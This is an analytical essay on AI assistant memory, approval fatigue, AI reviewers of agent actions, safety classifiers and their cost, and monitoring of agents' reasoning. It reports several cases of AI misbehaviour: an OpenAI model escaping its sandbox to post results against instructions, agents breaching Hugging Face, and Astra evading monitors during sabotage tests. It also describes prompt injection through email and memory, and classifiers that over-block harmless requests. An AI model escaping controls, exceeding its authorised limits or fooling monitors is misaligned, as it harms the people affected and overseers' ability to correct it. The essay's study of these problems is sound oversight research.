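The obvious benefit of memory is that customers don't have to explain a project again in each new conversation. In principle, the software could achieve this by resending every past conversation, but that would be very expensive.

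Suppose a customer has had 200 conversations of 5,000 tokens each, or a million tokens in total, and the model costs an illustrative $3 per million input tokens. Resending everything costs $3 per message, or $60 for a day of twenty messages. Sending a 2,000-token summary instead costs 0.6 cents per message, or 12 cents for the day. Reading each conversation once to write the summary adds 1.5 cents per conversation. The summary is 500 times cheaper to send whatever the price per token, although discounts for text that a server has recently processed would narrow the gap.

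Memory also makes customers reluctant to leave. *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions* (Frazier and Joseph, 2025) compares an agent to an executive assistant who has worked for someone for years. A better job is less appealing to that person if the assistant can't come too. The paper warns that companies might refuse to let customers move their memories, perhaps by claiming that the inferences are proprietary.

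Six months later, companies were competing to make switching easier, at least for incoming customers. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* is aimed at people who have "spent months teaching another AI" how they work. Anthropic and Google probably would not have built these tools unless they believed that memory was keeping people with their rivals. This is indirect evidence, since it reflects the companies' beliefs rather than how many customers stayed because of memory.

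The tools are also fairly crude. Anthropic's is a prompt that the customer pastes into the other chatbot, asking it to list everything it has stored about them. The wording reproduced in Willison (2026) ends by asking the chatbot to confirm that the list is complete, but the chatbot may be wrong. Google's tool can also import a full chat history, but it is unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Even a complete transfer may change the meaning of what is transferred. In Frazier and Joseph's example, one agent notes that a user likes emails to get to the point, and another takes this to mean that the user ignores niceties.

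This attachment, like any dependence on one model, lets the developer tighten its terms somewhat. But customers will object more strongly to losing the memory itself, and every import creates a second copy that the first developer can't delete.

### What memory does to behaviour

A stateless model's mistake affects one conversation, but a mistake in a memory store can affect every later conversation in which the software retrieves it. If 1% of saved facts are wrong and errors are independent, a store of 200 facts has an 87% chance of containing at least one error. Most such errors would be trivial, but an agent that books travel or files forms may act on one without mentioning it.

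OpenAI designed and scored its own tests of how well ChatGPT uses its memory, measuring whether the model recalled facts about the user, followed the user's preferences and took account of the passage of time. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results for the 2025 and 2026 systems. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, and adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. Long-term accuracy, apparently the test involving time, rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite these large gains, the 2026 system still fell short about a quarter of the time on that last measure.

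Flattery is a subtler risk. An assistant that knows a user's opinions knows more about how to please them. Answers score higher on these tests when they fit the user, so the tests wouldn't reveal an assistant that agrees too readily. Before giving memory to individual subscribers, Anthropic tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating or help people get around its safeguards. It found responses that needed correcting and changed how memory worked, but published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how common the problem was or how much of it remains.

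A controlled test would be simple because memory reaches the model as text. An experimenter can send the same question many times with a user's memory and many times without it, and count how often the answer shifts towards the user's known views. The developer can run this test on real memory stores, but outside researchers would need volunteers willing to share theirs.

Memory also gives attackers private information to steal and a lasting way to influence an agent. New America describes EchoLeak, an attack in which a prompt hidden in an email made an agent reveal private information from earlier conversations. It worked because the agent didn't separate the new text from its old memories. Text from a malicious email could also get into long-term memory and influence the agent long after the email is gone. OpenClaw tries to prevent this by keeping material from untrusted sources out of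 the process that writes its long-term memory file.

### Memory with limits

One option between full memory and none is to divide memory by task, so that an error or a secret stays in the task where it arose. Google (2026) designed the Gemini side panel in its office software so that a conversation in Docs doesn't appear in Sheets. ChatGPT has a project-only setting that stops memory from passing into or out of a project. When Anthropic launched memory in 2025, it gave each Claude project a separate store and called the boundary a safety guardrail.

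That boundary seems to have weakened. According to another Anthropic help page, Claude can use a project's memory in chats outside the project unless the user turns off the "Use account memory" setting. The company's main page on memory still describes project memories as separate. Sharing makes memory convenient, so commercial pressure would be expected to erode this kind of limit.

Chats without memory restore more of the original control. Claude's incognito chats neither use memory nor add to it. ChatGPT's temporary chats never update memory, but the user can choose whether they read it. Temporary chats that read memory are useful for finding faults, because one test doesn't change the memory that the next test starts from. OpenAI makes an exception for limited safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations, so even a temporary chat that the user has set not to read memory may not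 be completely stateless.

If people can inspect an agent's memory, they can find the entry that caused an error. OpenClaw's memory is the easiest to inspect, because it consists of files that anyone with access to the computer can open. A tutorial from Datawhale recommends backing up these files, except for passwords and keys, with Git, software that keeps earlier versions of files. An engineer can then restore the memory from before a fault and run the agent again. But few people will read hundreds of entries. In Brodsky's *When AI remembers everything*, the IBM researcher Payel Das warns that too much visibility may overwhelm users, though too little undermines trust.

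Expiry dates require less attention. Suppose 2% of stored facts go out of date each month. After two years, 38% of the original facts would be wrong, but deleting every fact after six months would keep the share below 12%. It would also delete facts that never change, such as an allergy, so a sensible system would give different kinds of fact different lifetimes. Frazier and Joseph discuss a rolling expiry date as a trade of continuity for safety.

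It matters whether software or the model enforces a note's expiry date. OpenClaw encourages agents to record in a note when it takes effect and when it expires, which helps with temporary permissions. But its documentation warns that memory "does not enforce policy". The model may overlook the expiry date, whereas a program can delete the note on that date regardless of what the model does.

Some business customers get the strictest limits. Anthropic's older memory system was on by default for organisations with Enterprise plans, but the new one is off until an owner enables it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with agreements under HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and OpenAI turns its improved memory off by default in its healthcare product. These customers face legal risks if an assistant remembers the wrong thing, so under the decision rule we would expect developers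 to keep this control for them. The rule gives much less reason to expect the same restraint in consumer products, where Anthropic turns memory on by default.

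## From approving each action to letting agents run unsupervised

An agent that remembers a user's work needs fewer instructions, so the user may have little left to do except click "approve". When a coding or office agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file or sending an email, the software around the model, often called the harness, shows the action to a person and carries it out only if the person approves. If the person refuses, the harness tells the model, which can try something else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that these checkpoints are part of the harness, not the model, so a vendor can add or remove them without retraining the model.

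Products differ in how often they ask the user for approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before every file change and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where by default it can edit the project's files but can't reach the internet. It asks when it needs to do something the sandbox doesn't allow.

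Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a day and a person spends 30 seconds reviewing each one. The reviews take 100 minutes. If the harness requires approval for only 5% of the actions, the person reviews ten, which takes 5 minutes. The agent also waits until the person notices each request. If that takes two minutes on average, 200 requests delay the work by 6 hours 40 minutes, and ten requests delay it by 20 minutes.

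A harness can safely refer fewer actions to a person for approval only if it still refers the dangerous ones. Let a be the share of dangerous actions it refers, and q the share of those that the person refuses. The person then stops a·q of the dangerous actions. When the harness refers every action, a is 1, but q may be very low. Referring fewer actions stops a larger share of the dangerous ones if it raises q by a larger factor than it lowers a.

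### Why people stop reading

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who spends 30 seconds reading each one will read for more than eight hours for every dangerous action they find. Approving actions unread, a habit known as approval fatigue, is faster and nearly always gives the same result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the requests they see, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they read some of what it shows them. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to refuse a single command.

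Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

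The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session can't explain why five testers in six missed the command early on. They may already have been in the habit of approving requests without reading them, failed to understand the command or cared little about a computer that wasn't theirs. Developers protecting their own systems might do better. Still, the result suggests that asking less often would not by itself make people attentive. If people gave rare requests the same attention as the testers gave early ones, the harness would have to pick out at least 80% of the dangerous actions for asking about a few actions to work better than asking about all of them.

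### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues worry about a loss of skill, which, unlike fatigue, may not pass with rest. They start from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to step in on the rare occasions it fails.

An agent's user has to pursue a goal while judging every step towards it, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. People therefore rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests. With fewer reasons to work things out for themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. Someone who learns a task with an agent's help may never acquire that knowledge.

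Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, training will reward a fluent but wrong explanation when a tired person approves it. Models could then learn to produce plans that are easy to skim and summaries that sound confident, which would weaken oversight further.

Anthropic's experiment shows that attention falls within a session, but not that skill falls over months. Much of the evidence for lasting harm comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from developers' own accounts. Knowledge of the task does seem to matter. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model rated users' expertise from transcripts of Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.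 If using agents does erode expertise, it would also make users less able to rescue a failing session.

One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent's user must approve steps in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change.

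Most of their remedies would slow people down or give them less to approve. An agent could finish a unit of work and present all its changes together, or a person could record a decision before seeing the agent's. Employers could rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also plant errors to see whether overseers catch them, much as the vendor did with Anthropic's testers. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so the only vendor to adopt these remedies could lose customers.

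### Whether interruption can replace approval

Experienced users may have found a better way to supervise agents than approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer.

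Although experienced users interrupt more often per turn, they may not interrupt more often per action, because their turns probably contain more actions. In Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, a typical message from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about 12. Combining the two studies gives roughly one interruption per 100 actions for newcomers and one per 130 for experienced users. The comparison is rough, since the first study measures experience by number of sessions and the second by knowledge of the task.

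Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the published categories don't separate these. Claude also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps when instructions are ambiguous, but it depends on the model recognising when it is uncertain.

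A person can interrupt an agent only if they are watching and the action is slow enough to stop. Requiring approval can prevent an agent from deleting a database, while interrupting it a second later may be too late. The stop button may also not work immediately. In a forum thread titled *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, a user of the code editor Cursor complained that actions already under way could still change files after the user pressed Stop.

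Most agent work still happens in short bursts, and the median Claude Code turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who connect their own software to Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

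The same data suggest that approval could be reserved for irreversible actions, which appeared to make up only 0.8% of the total. If a harness could identify these reliably, an agent taking 200 actions a day would need approval less than twice a day on average. A person could then still refuse the actions for which interrupting the agent is least useful.

When agents run unsupervised, the remaining human check is reviewing their work afterward. At Nuro, an Anthropic customer, agents work overnight and engineers review the finished code in the morning. But Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) that agents had written and projects had accepted in May and early June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them on GitHub, the site that hosted them. The sample is small, and a developer may have read the code without recording a review,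 but the finding gives little reason to assume that later review reliably replaces approving each action.

### Letting another model approve

Users who were tired of approving actions could turn off the permission checks, but this left them with little protection. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each introduced a mode in which another AI model reviews actions instead of the user.

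| Product | Introduced | What the model reviews | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | March 2026 | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Default for individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026 |
| Codex Auto-review | April 2026 | Requests to act outside the sandbox | Users or administrators turn it on |
| Cursor Auto-review | May 2026 | Actions that neither the user's list of permitted actions nor the sandbox covers | Recommended default from 29 May 2026 |

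In Claude Code, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because a persuasive one might lead the reviewer to approve something dangerous. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

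Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates from before the March launch. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. With so few real cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic warned that auto mode might be a step backwards for people who approved every action carefully.

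By August, Anthropic was presenting auto mode as safer than typical human approval. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester experiment, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed, so requiring both kinds of approval would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer working on a live system might catch many more of the commands the reviewer misses than these testers did, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

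Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

OpenAI's results show how much human time these modes save. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI, of which 720 crossed the sandbox boundary. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody 720 times, which is six hours of work at 30 seconds each. The automatic reviewer refused seven of these actions. The agent found an alternative for four, and the other three reached a person, which is 90 seconds of work at the same rate. In separate tests,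 the reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic actions that went dangerously beyond the user's request.

Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn against relying on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. OpenAI has strengthened the sandbox. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a post on a practitioner's blog, recent versions block a file request when the software can't determine whether the rules permit it.

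At Anthropic and OpenAI, the reviewer comes from the same company as the agent, so both may miss the same problems. Cursor's reviewer normally runs on a small Google model, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. This should reduce the risk when the agent uses another company's model. People and models make different mistakes, which is one reason to keep a person involved even if the model catches more problems on average.

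### Convenience and rivalry

Users were letting agents act without approval before vendors changed the defaults. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without asking, and Anthropic reports that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a program can do. These users were at an AI developer and using its own product, so convenience explains their choices better than competition between vendors does.

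Vendors encouraged the change too. Cursor closed its "Ask Every Time" setting to new users on 22 May 2026, a week before it made Auto-review the recommended default. Users can still get the same behaviour if they know to choose a list of permitted actions and leave it empty. In *Run mode not respected*, a complaint on Cursor's forum, Boudreaux reported that approving one command also switched on Auto-review, because a box in the approval request was already ticked. Cursor replied that the box was "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it hadn't made the user's consent clear enough.

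Anthropic's August announcement shows that vendors compete on productivity, price and security. It reported that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although these customers may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's computing costs. It also published a comparison with OpenAI in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of Claude's advantage came from the models rather than auto mode.

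Convenience probably created the demand, since even a company without competitors would have had users who bypassed its checks. Competition may have led the companies to introduce the new defaults sooner. The close launch dates fit that explanation but don't prove it, because all three companies faced the same complaints and had models capable of reviewing actions at about the same time.

This also isn't a clear example of competition removing a worthwhile control. Approving every action took a lot of time and, at least among the testers, prevented little harm. The vendors replaced it with a check that performed better in their own tests. People who did read the requests lose more if a new default leads them to stop. Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval, though each runs on a separate machine, which limits the damage it can do.

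In August Anthropic left auto mode off by default for its Enterprise plan so that administrators could review it, and they can disable it entirely. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps for individual and Team plans the following week. It said Enterprise administrators would receive notice before their own default changed. Claude's apps also do office work, where mistakes can be harder to undo than in code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file but nobody can reliably take back an email that the recipient has read.

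## The cost of monitoring a model while it runs

The models that now approve coding agents' actions are blocking checks, because the agent waits for their decision. Developers also use blocking checks in ordinary chats to stop a model from answering dangerous questions. A blocking check is based on the request and the model's output so far, and it must be quick because a customer is waiting. Reviewing activity afterward allows more time and context, but if a review reveals that a customer has spread a forbidden project over fifty harmless-looking requests, the developer can only close the account or strengthen its safeguards.

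A false alarm from a blocking check also stops a customer's work, whereas one in a later review takes up a reviewer's time. If customers' agents take a million actions a day and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them for later review, checking the 1,000 false alarms at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or a day's work for about ten people. The developer has to pay for that time, but it doesn't lose any sales because customers never notice the false alarms.

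### How delay and false alarms add up

A check that takes 300 milliseconds is barely noticeable in a chat, but it adds a full minute to a task of 200 successive actions. If each action takes five seconds, the task takes 6% longer. This percentage doesn't depend on the number of actions, but it rises as models get faster. At one second per action, the same check makes the task 30% longer.

False alarms get worse with length. Let f be the chance that the check wrongly stops a harmless action. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a task of n actions is

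1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a check wrongly flags 0.1% of actions, false alarms interrupt 2% of 20-action tasks, 18% of 200-action tasks and 86% of 2,000-action tasks. To interrupt only 1% of the 200-action tasks, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate twentyfold, to 0.005%. An interruption also wastes more time in a long task, because the customer is less likely to be watching. An agent that stops at midnight may sit idle for eight hours. Longer tasks therefore make blocking checks harder to sell, even if the checks are as accurate as before.

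In practice, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A security engineer may set off a check for hacking several times a day, while an accountant never does. The same number of false alarms then interrupts fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but the product may become almost unusable for some customers.

### What a check costs in computing

Anthropic has published unusually detailed costs for one kind of blocking check. Its Constitutional Classifiers are smaller models that screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote rules about what Claude may and may not help with, used a model to generate examples from those rules, and trained the classifiers on them. Anthropic says the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

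*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. A company that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would have paid another $237 million for this check alone.

The later version, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, adds only about 1%. Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A cheap first stage looks at everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better, more expensive classifier. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share e, the average cost is

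c₁ + e·c₂

In an intermediate design, the first stage cost a third as much per exchange as the second and sent about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average cost per exchange was therefore about 43% of the second stage's, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that average. To save more, Anthropic had to make the first stage cheaper.

A linear probe monitors a language model using its activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes for each token and normally discards. The probe multiplies these by weights learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.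 Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero. The probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost falls to about 0.055c₂, roughly an eighth of the intermediate design's. The probe checks the reply as the model writes it, so a long reply has many chances to set off a false alarm. Anthropic averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens to make one odd word less likely to stop a harmless answer.

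| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses per million attempts by testers | Customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, with separate checks on requests and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of requests with the older system to 0.05% with the final one. Anthropic reports a fall of 87%, but measures it from a rate of 0.38%. The two-stage design without a probe refused even fewer requests. The improvement in security could be due to luck, since testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system and would have found three or four at the older system's rate. There is much stronger evidence that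 the final system uses less computing power.

These rates come from all of a model's traffic, much of which is not long agent tasks. If a check with a 0.05% false alarm rate examined every action separately, it would still interrupt almost 10% of 200-action tasks. The 1% figure also assumes that the classifiers protect Claude Opus 4, a large model. The second stage would be a larger share of a smaller model's cost.

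The decision rule treats c as fixed, but here the developer kept a costly control and made it much cheaper. Commercial pressure may have helped, since Cunningham and colleagues say that the first version's computing cost and refusals limited its use. However, the classifiers detect only one narrow group of dangers, and a few paragraphs of text can be enough to recognise a harmful request of that kind. Detecting an agent's misuse of its access to a company's computers may require much more context.

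### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the probability at which it blocks. Let p be that probability, H the harm that a harmful request would cause and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when pH exceeds (1 − p)B, or when

p > B/(B + H)

Suppose a harmful request that gets through does $100,000 of damage (H), and blocking a harmless request loses $1 of value (B). Society would want the classifier to block any request with more than about a 0.001% chance of being harmful. A developer that bears all of B but only 1% of H would prefer a threshold of about 0.1%, a hundred times higher. Almost everyone the stricter classifier blocked would be innocent.

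Anthropic chose a strict threshold for Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's cybersecurity classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes harmful requests less likely to get through, and someone who gets slightly past the classifier may still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate customers.

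Anthropic says that it accepted the false alarms so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available. The alternative was probably to sell the model to far fewer people. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. In this case, the control helped Anthropic sell its product despite the false alarms.

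Anthropic also reduced B. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the software notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the example above, if this reduced the cost of a wrongly blocked request from $1 to 10 cents, the developer's preferred threshold would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. A fallback model thus lets a developer be stricter without losing as much business. Customers can turn off automatic switching, but then a blocked request pauses the conversation until they edit it or choose another model.

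As of September 2026, Anthropic charged customers for certain requests that its classifiers blocked before Claude had written anything, including those blocked by the biology classifier. Anthropic says that charging for these requests discourages coordinated attacks and that false alarms are rarest in the categories where it charges. Customers could still be charged when a classifier blocked a harmless request.

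Before restoring Fable 5 after its suspension in June, Anthropic added a classifier for a technique that Amazon researchers had used to get around the model's safeguards. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly blocks more coding and debugging requests than before. According to Anthropic, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could do. The classifier averted so little harm that the government's intervention is the better explanation for why Anthropic accepted more false alarms. Political and legal pressure can push a developer towards stricter monitoring than its own estimate of the danger would justify.

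Customers push in the other direction, toward blocking fewer requests. At launch, Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew some harmless requests would initially be blocked and was working to improve the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that an update reduced switches to a weaker model after biology questions by about 85% in the company's testing. The classifier may have become better at recognizing harmless requests, or it may simply block less. Determining which would require comparing the share of harmful requests it missed before and after the update.

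### Checking a whole task

A series of actions can do harm even if each action looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model designed to work alone for very long periods, which a limited number of OpenAI staff were using. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met the same barrier.

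After several incidents of this kind, OpenAI temporarily stopped using the model and built a monitor that follows the whole task. If the model appears to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false. The monitor has some of the context available to a later review and can intervene like a blocking check, but some harm may occur before the pattern becomes clear.

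A monitor that rereads the whole task after every action can require far more computing than one that reads each action once. If each of 200 actions produces 1,000 tokens, a monitor that reads each action once processes 200,000 tokens. One that rereads everything so far after every action processes 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or about 20 million, a hundred times as many. Rereading only after every twentieth action reduces the total to 1.1 million, but up to 20 actions may then take place before the monitor sees them. Reusing earlier computation would also reduce the amount of computing, so these figures are only a guide to how quickly it can grow.

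OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small number of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be low severity. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt employees less. OpenAI says this hasn't weakened the safeguards, but gives no error rates. Even a monitor that no customer uses can therefore come under pressure to raise fewer alarms.

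### What OpenAI was watching before the Hugging Face breach

When some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered most of the company's internal use of coding agents and many of its training runs for advanced models, but they didn't cover the hacking tests in which the breach began.

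OpenAI had switched off its usual blocking checks in these tests to measure everything the models could do, so nothing refused the agents' actions. That aim doesn't explain why monitors were missing too, because software that only reads an agent's reasoning needn't affect the agent's score. According to the company's technical report, monitoring had concentrated on coding rather than on research work of this kind.

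Ordinary security tools and staff noticed parts of what was happening. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the agents' improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert came after the agents overloaded a software service and it failed. OpenAI took the service offline and made repairs, then resumed the tests two days later. The breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until after another alert on 19 July.

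OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitors it used by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it made this estimate when it already knew what to look for, and during its investigation it had made a monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. Even if the estimate is right, the alert in June shows that people can investigate a warning and still let the activity continue.

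The company has since begun requiring staff to pause the activity after a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, staff waited for strong evidence of danger before pausing. The new rule causes relatively little disruption in an internal test, because no customer's business stops. It would cause much more if the agent were running a company's payroll.

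After-the-fact review also had problems. Fortune (2026) reports that the outside investigator Ryan Greenblatt found AI-written analysis of the incident's records often wrong, incomplete or hard to understand. Fortune takes this as a reason to doubt that AI models can monitor other models' reasoning. But noticing that one agent is discussing stolen passwords is much easier than reconstructing the actions of hundreds of agents, so a monitor may be good enough to raise an alarm even if people have to work out what happened.

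The breach and the trouble with the long-running model provide little evidence about customer pressure, because both happened inside OpenAI, where no customer was paying for a faster test or complaining about a check. They show that a developer can leave important work unmonitored without such pressure, so gaps in the monitoring of commercial products may have other causes too.

### The price of readable reasoning

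The monitors that OpenAI wished it had been running depend on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. If a model writes that it is about to use someone else's password, a monitor can raise an alarm before the model does so. This works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing, a property researchers call monitorability.

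Reading a model's reasoning takes computing power. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it began monitoring all customers' use of the model with tools, looking for signs that the model was acting against its instructions or its users' interests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitoring system is based on an internal one that alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI added this expensive control to a commercial product in a competitive market, soon after an incident that had damaged its reputation. This fits the decision rule if the incident raised the company's estimate of the harm it would bear.

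Keeping the reasoning readable may be a greater burden, because a developer might have to give up more efficient designs. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "looped Transformers". A standard model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped one passes it through some of them repeatedly. A looped model can therefore do more of its work in activations, which people can't read, before it writes anything.

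Suppose a model with less readable reasoning did the same work for 20% less. A rival that kept its model's reasoning readable would have 25% higher costs, and would have to charge more or earn less. Customers would notice a higher price immediately, while the benefit would mostly be avoided accidents, some of which would have harmed other people. The decision rule implies that developers would find this kind of control hard to keep.

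OpenAI's new model, Astra, is harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it isn't clear why. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. In an earlier study, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote in their chains of thought, even when they knew someone was monitoring them, and concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk at the time. But Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

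Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people asked the model to evade monitoring, so it is little help in estimating how often Astra would try to do so unprompted. OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often with Astra. But there could be fewer flags either because Astra misbehaved less or because the monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. Astra also stayed within its limits better in other tests, so missed misbehaviour is less likely to explain the whole difference.

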